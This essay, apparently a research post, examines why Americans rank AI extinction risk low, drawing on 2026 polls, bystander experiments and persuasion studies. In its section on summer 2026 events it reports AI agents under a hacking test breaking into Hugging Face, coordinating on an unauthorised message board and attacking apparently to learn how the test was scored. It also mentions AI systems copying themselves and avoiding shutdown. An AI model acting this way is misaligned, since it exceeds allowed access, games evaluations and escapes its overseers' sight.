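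In a 2025 poll by the organisation Seismic, cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. An AP-NORC poll from September 2026 looks more encouraging for campaigners. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, about as many as wanted it to protect workers. But "human control" is broad enough that Theusch could endorse it because he wants a human behind the wheel.

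### Why the nearer worry wins

In the last week of October, 66% of the likely voters in the *National Pre-election Study* said petrol prices were going up where they lived. They see and pay those prices every time they fill the tank. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks AI's dangers will stay theoretical for voters until they notice the effects in their own lives. He compares the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022.

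The comparison is reasonable for jobs, since mass redundancies would leave many angry voters, but it is less reassuring for extinction because no voters would survive to hold anyone responsible.

Psychologists used to explain such neglect by a "finite pool of worry", in which a new fear pushes out an old one. Sisco and colleagues (2023) tested this during the Covid-19 pandemic. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but they did not find that worry about one reduced worry about the other. Something similar may be true of AI. Someone can be as frightened of it as they were last year but have no time to think about it while their mother is in hospital.

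The parties also give Denise little reason to vote on AI. In July, 51% of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure among 12 subjects. The budget deficit was next at 33%. In September, Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. If Denise comes to think AI matters more than anything else, but both candidates in her district have the same vague position on it, her vote will depend on her second most important issue. She may well tell a pollster that healthcare decides how she votes.

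Low rankings may therefore partly reflect what politicians offer voters. Candidates who see AI near the bottom of the list will talk about something else, and voters who never hear candidates disagree about AI have no reason to move it up. That could change quickly. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, fearing that China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles the issue, so his opponents have an incentive to challenge him on it.

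### Whether to campaign on jobs or on extinction

If people care most about jobs, bills and their children, campaigners could start from those concerns. Transformer describes a sharp dispute about whether they should.

Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks campaigns about AI risk must take up people's nearer worries. He argues that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape them. In his view, the people who fight hardest are those AI is already hurting, such as graduates who can't find work and women whose faces appear in fake pornography. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but wants to lead people to the subject by "side roads", through other concerns about AI. Both can cite the small turnout when people campaign on superintelligence alone.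 In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the idea of a popular movement. He expects that a coalition formed around everyone's complaints would drop the issue of extinction before it got a law passed, because popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could destroy both. Sherman provided an example of this danger. The Center for AI Safety parted with him soon after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the words.

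Which of them is right depends largely on whether a law that satisfies the coalition would also make a catastrophe less likely. In the Blue Rose poll, nearly 60% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI over giving tech companies incentives to innovate, and 55% wanted companies to bear financial responsibility for the American jobs that AI eliminates. A government could give those workers generous benefits without changing the race to superintelligence. It could even fund the benefits by taxing AI companies, which would give it an interest in their growth. This supports Leicht's view. A local ban on data centres might also just move them to the next county.

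Other measures serve both purposes. Halting the development of more powerful systems would also protect some jobs, and independent testing before release could catch both models that help fraudsters and models that evade control. McCoy's approach therefore makes most sense if campaigners choose the shared demand first and then recruit allies for it, though a coalition that large may not let them choose it. Leicht offers no alternative source of pressure on politicians, and admits he has no solution to the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else. In experiments, messages about jobs and children do better than messages about extinction, but a popular message can still lead to the wrong law.

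### What one person can do

Sherman thinks the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference", which most people have good reason to doubt.

The economist Mancur Olson set out the basic problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everybody benefits from a result, whether or not they helped to bring it about, each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose that an international agreement would cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and that if Denise spends an evening campaigning for it, she has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether it is adopted. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13 million, which would make the agreement worth $130,000 to her. A one in ten million chance of gaining that is worth about a cent, which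 is less than the evening is worth to her.

If Denise counts the benefit to all Americans, the same evening is worth about $4.4 million, so a public-spirited person might campaign even if a selfish one would not. People do vote, give blood and march, which is hard to explain with Olson's argument alone. They usually do so with friends, through a church, union or party that asks them to come and notices if they don't. Someone who opposes a data centre can join with neighbours, attend a council meeting and complain to an official. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University, quoted in EconoTimes, says AI meets a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Denise has nowhere she could usefully go to oppose the race to superintelligence.

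Fatalism is another reason people don't act. Unlike free riders, who expect others to solve the problem, fatalists think nobody will. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped run a poll on AI's environmental effects, told the Associated Press that he doubted there would be "any putting the milk back in the bottle". Newspapers also often describe AI's progress as inevitable. If even the heads of AI companies say they need governments to slow the race, an ordinary person may reasonably conclude that she can't slow it herself.

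But fatalism can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an agreement needs 10 million active supporters, and 30 million people would join the campaign if they expected it to succeed. If each of them expects only a few thousand others to join, none of them will, and the campaign will fail only because they all expected it to.

Some people who feel powerless may turn to violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. Transformer argues that ordinary political organising would give such anger a better outlet and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might have feared.

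### The smoke-filled room

People also look to one another to judge whether there is an emergency. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at a city university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, smoke began to enter through a small vent in the wall. The experimenters watched for up to six minutes to see who would report it.

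- Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke (75%).
- Of eight groups of three students, only three groups contained anybody who reported it (38%).
- Of ten students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, one reported it (10%).

The result for the groups of three is worse than it looks, because any of the three members could have reported the smoke. If each had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, the chance of all three failing to do so would have been 0.25<sup>3</sup>, or under 2%, so about 98% of groups should have reported it. The students with the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept filling in the questionnaire.

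Latané and Darley proposed that people try to look calm while they work out what is happening. Each student saw the others' calm faces and took them as evidence that nothing was wrong. This is a form of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly think few others do.

Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He pointed out that a fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. It does this even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. He argued that there would be no such signal for AI. Systems would become more capable, experts would keep disagreeing about how much that meant, and ordinary people would never be able to panic without embarrassment.

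In September 2026, AI executives called for a slowdown. This came closer to an alarm than anything Yudkowsky could cite in 2017, but it did not have the effect of one, partly because the President publicly disagreed.

The experiment only partly fits the polls. Almost all the students who failed to report the smoke had persuaded themselves that it was harmless. They thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a truth gas. Seeing others stay calm had changed what they believed. If the same thing happened with AI, it would explain why some people dismiss the danger, but not why a quarter of voters think extinction likely and still rank other issues higher.

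Another experiment Darley and Latané published the same year is closer to those voters' situation. Students sitting in separate booths heard, over an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Many of the students who stayed put were trembling and asked whether the victim was all right, so they had not decided the seizure was harmless. Each could hope somebody else was already dealing with it, much as Denise may assume the government has people working on AI.

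Groups of bystanders often do act. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security camera footage of 219 public quarrels and fights in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and someone was more likely to step in when more people were present. Bystanders at a street fight can see what is wrong and what to do about it, whereas people can hardly see either in the case of AI.

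### Do people underestimate each other's worry?

Most people agree that climate change calls for action. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. Campaigners against AI could hope that a majority already shares their concerns too, but doesn't realize how many others do.

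One direct measurement for AI points the other way. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, Americans overestimated how many others thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. But this result concerns only a belief about the next decade, not worry or support for a policy. Concern has also grown so much since then that people's guesses may now lag behind actual opinion, as they often do when opinion changes fast.

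Pluralistic ignorance about AI is still a hypothesis, and the evidence from 2023 counts somewhat against it. A pollster could test it cheaply by asking people whether they would support an international halt and what share of other Americans they think would. If the guesses were far too low, publishing the real number might partly serve as a fire alarm, by showing people that others share their view. If the guesses were about right, people like Denise's neighbours really are preoccupied with other things.

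## Whether arguments or events change people's minds

The four explanations lead to different predictions about what would change people's minds. If people haven't heard about AI risk, a clear account of it should raise concern, especially among those who knew least. If psychology is the obstacle, the same account should have little effect, but a frightening event should have a large one because people can easily remember it. If the public has good reasons to doubt the risk, arguments and events should change people's minds only to the extent that they provide new evidence. If people have nearer worries and no way to act, an argument or event might convince them that the danger is real without making it a priority.

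### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that AI trained on human writing might be well placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of them.

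The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it.

| Had heard or read about the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
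| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts probably kept their estimates because they had already heard the arguments. Greater initial worry does not explain it, because the groups began with similar estimates. The pattern is what we would expect if people lack information, but it also fits the view that people respond sensibly to evidence, since an argument is new only to someone who has not heard it.

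The audience was unusual, however. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. There was also no control group that heard a different talk, and some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to Soares, who was also one of the researchers. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took it would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a week.

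### Articles, videos and slogans

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested written warnings on people who had not chosen to hear about extinction. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans recruited through the Prolific website read excerpts from three articles on the catastrophic risks and major harms of AI, and passed a comprehension test. One excerpt compared AI's possible power with that of nuclear weapons.

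Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith that testing could make it safe. The researchers calculated that the results on AI's effect were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. For safety testing, the figure was about 37. The result for loss of control, the belief closest to the argument about extinction, was inconclusive. A change in that belief was harder to detect because the group was small and the questions about it differed before and after reading.

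Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions used human terms, saying that AI "thinks" and "decides", and others avoided them. The wording had little or no effect on readers' opinions, which suggests that the substance of the warnings changed the first group's opinions.

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran similar tests with news articles and videos about extinction. Participants listed likely causes of human extinction before and after reading or watching something about AI, and many added AI the second time. This shows that they understood the material, but not necessarily that they believed it, because people can easily list a cause they have just read about or seen in a video.

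*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 short messages to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

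Existential risk ranked last overall, behind jobs and children in particular, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public and had argued that talk of extinction would fail, got the result they expected. Their method is sound for ranking messages, but it cannot show whether the last-placed message had no effect or just a smaller one than the others, and participants did not have to sign a petition.

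These results are consistent with each other if arguments about extinction can change what people think but do less to make them act. That favours the view that people have more immediate worries. However, the results could also arise if people found the arguments about jobs better supported.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

Most of these studies gave people less than an hour to think. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one that lasted eight weeks, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups read, questioned one another and looked for the sources of their disagreement. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together on a fair test of their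 dispute.

At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

A lack of information can't explain their disagreement, since by then both sides knew each other's arguments well. The groups also agreed more than those figures suggest. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in human wellbeing. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and wanted a great deal of evidence before expecting otherwise. The groups differed in world view, meaning their basic assumptions about what is normal.

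The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. But on average, the participants expected that learning whether evaluators had found this would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. If people who had studied the subject for two months expected to move so little, a single incident seems unlikely to settle the matter for everyone else.

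Most of the 22 people had thought about forecasting or AI for years. The experts at the Harvard lecture also barely changed their minds. People with few settled opinions about AI have less to defend, so the two groups' failure to agree is poor evidence that the public can't be persuaded.

### How firmly people hold other beliefs

In experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) found that corrections usually moved people a little towards the facts, including on subjects where their party had a stake. Psychologists had once feared a "backfire effect", in which correcting people made them cling harder to their mistakes. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. Wood and Porter found no general tendency for corrections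 to backfire.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often distrust anyone who corrects them. The systematic review *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* found that earlier attempts mostly had small effects. About half of these attempts used "priming" tasks, such as exercises that get people to think analytically, rather than arguing against the theory.

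In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model, which argued against the evidence each person gave. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

In a follow-up, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked. People rated their confidence in a theory from 0 to 100 before and after, and their ratings fell by these amounts:

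- 10.9 points in the original form of the conversation.
- 9.1 points when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds.
- 11.9 points when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate.
- 11.6 points when the AI had instructions to inform people and not to persuade them.
- 3.8 points when the AI had instructions to persuade them without evidence or reasoning.

Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect, though the groups were too small to reveal modest differences between the other versions. In a second experiment, a single tailored message, with no conversation, produced about four fifths of the effect. The conversations also lowered confidence by eight points among people who called the theory very important to how they understood the world. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*,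 found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so deference to a machine can't be the main reason.

This counts against the stronger versions of the psychological explanation, in which people do not respond to evidence that threatens their world view. A tailored argument can weaken someone's belief in a conspiracy theory even when they consider it central to their understanding of the world. But most participants still believed the theory afterwards. In the first experiment, only about one in six of those who had leaned towards belief ended up leaning against it.

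The comparison with AI risk has a serious weakness. The AI could refute many conspiracy theories with facts that experts accept, such as the temperature at which steel weakens, but nobody has facts of that kind about superintelligence. A campaigner using the same method on Denise could give her good evidence that AI agents have broken rules, but only an argument that a later system would kill everyone. If people change their minds because of facts, we would expect her to accept the first claim more readily than the second, and that would not make her closed-minded.

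### An argument has to reach people first

Nearly all these experiments paid people to focus on the arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people encounter arguments in ordinary life. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

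The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The eight weeks of hints moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the conversation would produce a swing of 21 percentage points and the hints a swing of one point.

The hints did little partly because so few people received them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added news stories and suggested questions about the economy to get people talking, but 40% still never saw a mention. Those who did usually saw a passing remark rather than a full argument.

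AI risk is a different subject, and a public campaign can be much more forceful than a chatbot's hints, but its effect on national opinion still depends on both how many people it reaches and what share of them it persuades. Suppose one American adult in 20 watches a documentary on loss of control, and it makes 20% of those viewers want a treaty they had not wanted before. If the effect lasts, national support rises by one percentage point, far less than the result among viewers alone would suggest.

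The effect may also fade. In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. Three weeks later, about 60% of the change in opinion remained.

These results qualify the view that people have not been told about AI risk. Campaigners are probably right that a good explanation would change many people's minds, but most people will not sit through one unless somebody pays them or they already care. A dramatic event might give them a reason to listen.

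### The summer and autumn of 2026

Three events in 2026 gave people new reasons to think about AI risk:

1. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored.
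2. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned and gave his warning about extinction.
3. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

The break-in was fully an event, because software did something its makers had not intended. The resignation and the call for a slowdown were closer to arguments, because they were warnings from people. They probably also gave journalists a reason to cover the July incident again.

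A political research firm happened to be testing messages about AI when the details of the break-in came out. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened. The script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July, cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in, which made a "sizable" difference. People who would earlier have taken the danger for scaremongering now had an example, and many were horrified.

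The firm published no sample sizes or scores. It also changed the script in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and the people in the two rounds may have differed. The result is therefore only a promising hint that conservatives respond more to an incident than to a warning from an executive.

Most participants in the August groups had never heard of the break-in. Although it was an attack by hundreds of AI agents, news of it had apparently not reached them within a month. An event can't change the opinions of people who don't know about it. Somebody had to explain the break-in to these participants, so for them it worked like any other argument.

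### Before and after

Researchers can use the year's events as a natural experiment, comparing opinion before and after something they did not arrange. To do this, they need to ask the same question both times.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life hardly changed between March and September 2026. It had risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, so the large increase came before any of the three events.

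Over the same eleven months, the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. The share with no opinion about AI's effect on their lives fell from 18% to 11%, so some of the new pessimists probably had no opinion before. Worry about work and distrust of the industry seem more likely than rogue agents to have caused the rise in pessimism.

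A question about daily life is a poor test of beliefs about extinction, though. Denise could become much more afraid that AI will kill everyone and still expect it to help with her accounts in the meantime. Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for its question about human survival, and The Express Tribune reported none for the Public First poll it covered in September. The majorities in those polls therefore cannot show how much the warnings changed people's minds.

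In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. That share was down to 37% in March 2025 but back up to 43% by that June (YouGov, 2025). The six-point rise in three months happened without an event like the one at Hugging Face. The 2023 figure may have been unusually high because the poll came at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT and just after a well-known open letter calling for a pause.

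Gallup (2026) found a similar dip in the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, followed by a rise to 39% in 2026. A comparison of only 2023 and 2026 would miss the dip.

The share of people who name AI unprompted, as measured by the Existential Risk Observatory, rose by ten points between December 2025 and August 2026. The break-in may have contributed, but so may many other events in those eight months.

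The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured change more reliably because it questioned the same people twice. Its second round ended on 19 July, before most people could have heard about the break-in. Expectations of AI's effect on the country had barely changed since the first round, but opposition to new data centres in people's own areas had risen from 49% to 61%. Opinion about AI can evidently change quickly without a catastrophe when the subject is a nearby building. This is the clearest support in the polls for the view that people put nearer worries first.

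In June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Kobe Yank-Jacobs said in a discussion published by The Argument that people might not prioritize AI until there was a crisis. The speakers noted that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI had already gone furthest. People there perhaps had something to react to. The break-in injured nobody and cost most people nothing, so it was not the kind of crisis Yank-Jacobs had in mind and doesn't show how the public would respond to an AI disaster with victims.

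### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

The biggest change since 2023 is in which people worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov found in September 2026 that this concern had risen by 19 points among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives. If events alone had changed people's minds, concern should have risen in both groups, since both lived through the same events, including AI agents breaking into a company.

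YouGov's polls from the years in between suggest when the gap opened:

| Date | View | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| August 2025 | Picked AI as a likely cause of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
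| September 2026 | Call the risks of AI very serious | 53% | 29% |

The table gives only a rough idea, because the questions differ and some compare liberals with conservatives while others compare parties. In October 2025, Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, found no significant effect of political alignment on Americans' overall concern about AI. But in YouGov's survey of early 2026, months before the break-in, Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans about technology. So the gap probably began to open around the turn of the year, and the events of the summer may have widened it. By mid-September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), the parties were 24 points apart on whether AI's risks were very serious.

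Few people have time to study AI policy, so they probably rely on the views of parties, politicians and experts they trust. Political scientists call these signals elite cues. In an experiment, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed students a welfare policy and told them which party supported it. Liberal students backed a harsh policy if they believed Democrats did, and conservative students backed a generous one if they believed Republicans did. Most thought they had judged the policy on its merits.

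John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes how political leaders shape opinion across a whole country. When leaders of both parties agree, people who follow politics tend to move toward the leaders' position. When the leaders split, their followers split too, and the most attentive followers move furthest apart because they are the most likely to hear what their leaders say.

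Whether the same argument persuades people can depend on whose side the speaker seems to be on. In 2026 conservatives heard President Trump oppose a slowdown while the heads of AI companies asked for one. Liberals had no such reason to discount the warnings, and many already disliked an administration they saw as close to the technology industry. The July focus groups' reaction to Musk, Altman and Amodei fits this account, as does the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. In that experiment, ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics and persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased.

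The polls alone can't prove that cues caused the divergence. The people who call themselves liberals in 2026 are not all the same people who did in 2023, and some who were worried about AI may have moved left for other reasons. Liberals may also have reacted to job losses, data centres or the President himself. If Zaller is right, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely. Pollsters could check this with data they already have.

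Elite cues do not fit neatly into any of the four explanations. People who trust a leader's judgement can reasonably treat the leader's cues as information, although the cues are not information about AI. Following a cue resembles the identity-protective reasoning that Dan Kahan describes, but a person can do it without feeling any threat to their identity. Elite cues do help explain why the same news can raise concern on one side only, which the other accounts do not explain well.

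If campaigners persuade one party to take up AI risk, that party's voters would have a reason to care about it, but the other party's voters might have a reason not to. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that on climate change, messages from Democratic politicians in the news seemed to push Republican voters towards scepticism. Conservatives' concern about AI and extinction has not fallen in this way and remains substantial, at 44%.

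### Whether the concern will last

Alarm about a public problem often fades whether or not anyone solves it. The economist Anthony Downs described the pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), and called it the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. The problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event brings the problem to everyone's notice, and people are confident that something can be done.
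3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it had at the start.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that don't hurt most people day to day and that come from arrangements that benefit many. AI risk has both features. A person who uses AI at work and owns shares in technology companies through a pension has something to lose from a halt. In YouGov's figures, concern was high in 2023, had fallen by early 2025 and then recovered, which also looks like one turn of the cycle.

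But AI may not follow the pattern to the end. Downs was writing about problems that change slowly, such as pollution, whereas AI companies release more capable systems every few months, and each could cause a new incident. Even concern about the environment has risen and fallen several times since 1972, and many people still care about it.

Downs also observed that agencies and laws created during the period of enthusiasm usually outlive it. The United States set up its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, near the peak of interest, and the agency kept working after the public lost interest. A later loss of interest in AI would matter less if governments acted during a peak, and they may never act if they wait for years of steady public demand. On Downs's account, stage three is the important one for AI, because people who have just become alarmed have not yet had to decide what they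 would give up.

### A study that could separate the explanations

No published study has compared an argument with an event using the same people and the same questions. Researchers could do so with a large random sample of Americans, divided by chance into four groups:

- People in the first would read a clear, fair explanation of how AI might escape human control, including the best objections.
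- People in the second would read a factual account of the break-in at Hugging Face, with no argument about extinction.
- People in the third would read both.
- People in the fourth would read something unrelated.

The researchers would ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is, how AI ranks among other issues and which policies they support. They would then invite each person to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a member of Congress, and repeat the questions after a month and after six months. Each group would need about 1,600 people, or 6,400 in all, for the study to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. Comparing liberals with conservatives would take at least twice as many people. The study would be expensive for a university department but a small expense for a foundation that spends millions on campaigns about AI.

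The researchers should also interview a few hundred new people every week to study events as people encounter them in daily life. When an incident happened, they could compare people interviewed just before it with those interviewed just after, which would rule out most slower causes, such as rising unemployment. They would need to ask whether people had heard of the incident, and from whom.

The most important result would be how much effort people made. If those who read the explanation became much more worried and stayed worried, but wrote to Congress no more often than those who read about something unrelated, telling more people would be a poor use of a campaign's money unless the campaign also gave them something to do that they believed would work. If they wrote more often, the Existential Risk Observatory would have been right. If they remained unworried but could state the argument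 accurately and explain what they thought was wrong with it, campaigners would have to answer their objections.

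## How much change people would accept

The four explanations also lead to different expectations about what people would agree to. If people defend the existing order, or have good reasons to distrust the alternatives, support should fall as a proposal takes more power from states and companies. If they have never heard of such proposals, or see no way to bring them about, a pollster who described one might find more support than politicians expect. Testing this would require polls on far-reaching change, but pollsters have asked almost only about ordinary regulation.

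### Safety standards

A large majority of Americans want AI companies to follow safety rules. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if the standards slowed AI development, while 9% opposed it.

Many people seem to support rules like these even when they find objections to them convincing. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a survey of 1,202 American adults, who read a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides before they answered. Experts from each side had checked the material. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test before they could make decisions in fields such as healthcare, banking and hiring. Between 59% and 69% of people found the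 arguments against it convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation, but 79% favoured the test.

Support for regulation is lower when the poll question mentions a benefit of the alternative. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

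### Slowing down or stopping

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but fewer want it to stop. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of five polls. In two of them, people chose from similar lists of what American AI companies should do.

| Answer | CBS News, 16–18 September 2026 | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
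| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Go faster | 7% | 5% |

Opinion can hardly have changed this much in a week. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", and the first two options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS asked about AI research and development in general, with no such condition. People who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop may have pictured a few months' delay for testing, while those who gave CBS the same answer may have pictured the end of research on new medicines. Quinnipiac's wording gave people a reason to stop and a point at which companies could start again, which probably explains most of the gap.

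Other polls in Hendrix's comparison asked only whether AI was moving too fast. In early October, 71% of registered voters told The Economist and YouGov that it was. This doesn't show that they support regulation, since a person can dislike the pace of AI and still not want the government to set it. The CBS poll did ask what should happen, and 68% of Democrats but 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

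Even the people who chose "stop" were not asking for a different world order. Both questions were about companies in the United States, and Congress could use its existing powers to order those companies to stop while Chinese companies carried on.

### Pauses and bans

Between about half and two thirds of Americans support a pause, depending on the question. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September poll by Public First for Politico in which 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development outright, while 31% took the opposite view. Kamala Harris's voters favoured a pause over continuing by 58% to 28%, and Donald Trump's by 44% to 40%.

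Support had been higher a year earlier, when the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. An even larger share, 68% of voters, backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

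Part of the difference between 48% and 64% may come from what people had to give up. Public First offered AI's potential benefits as a reason to continue. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), people rated each approach separately, so they could support several that conflict. The three most popular were heavily regulated development, regulation like that of medicines, and regulation like that of software, which in practice is much looser. Among the people who knew least about what AI can do, a pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, so some of them probably approved of whatever they read.

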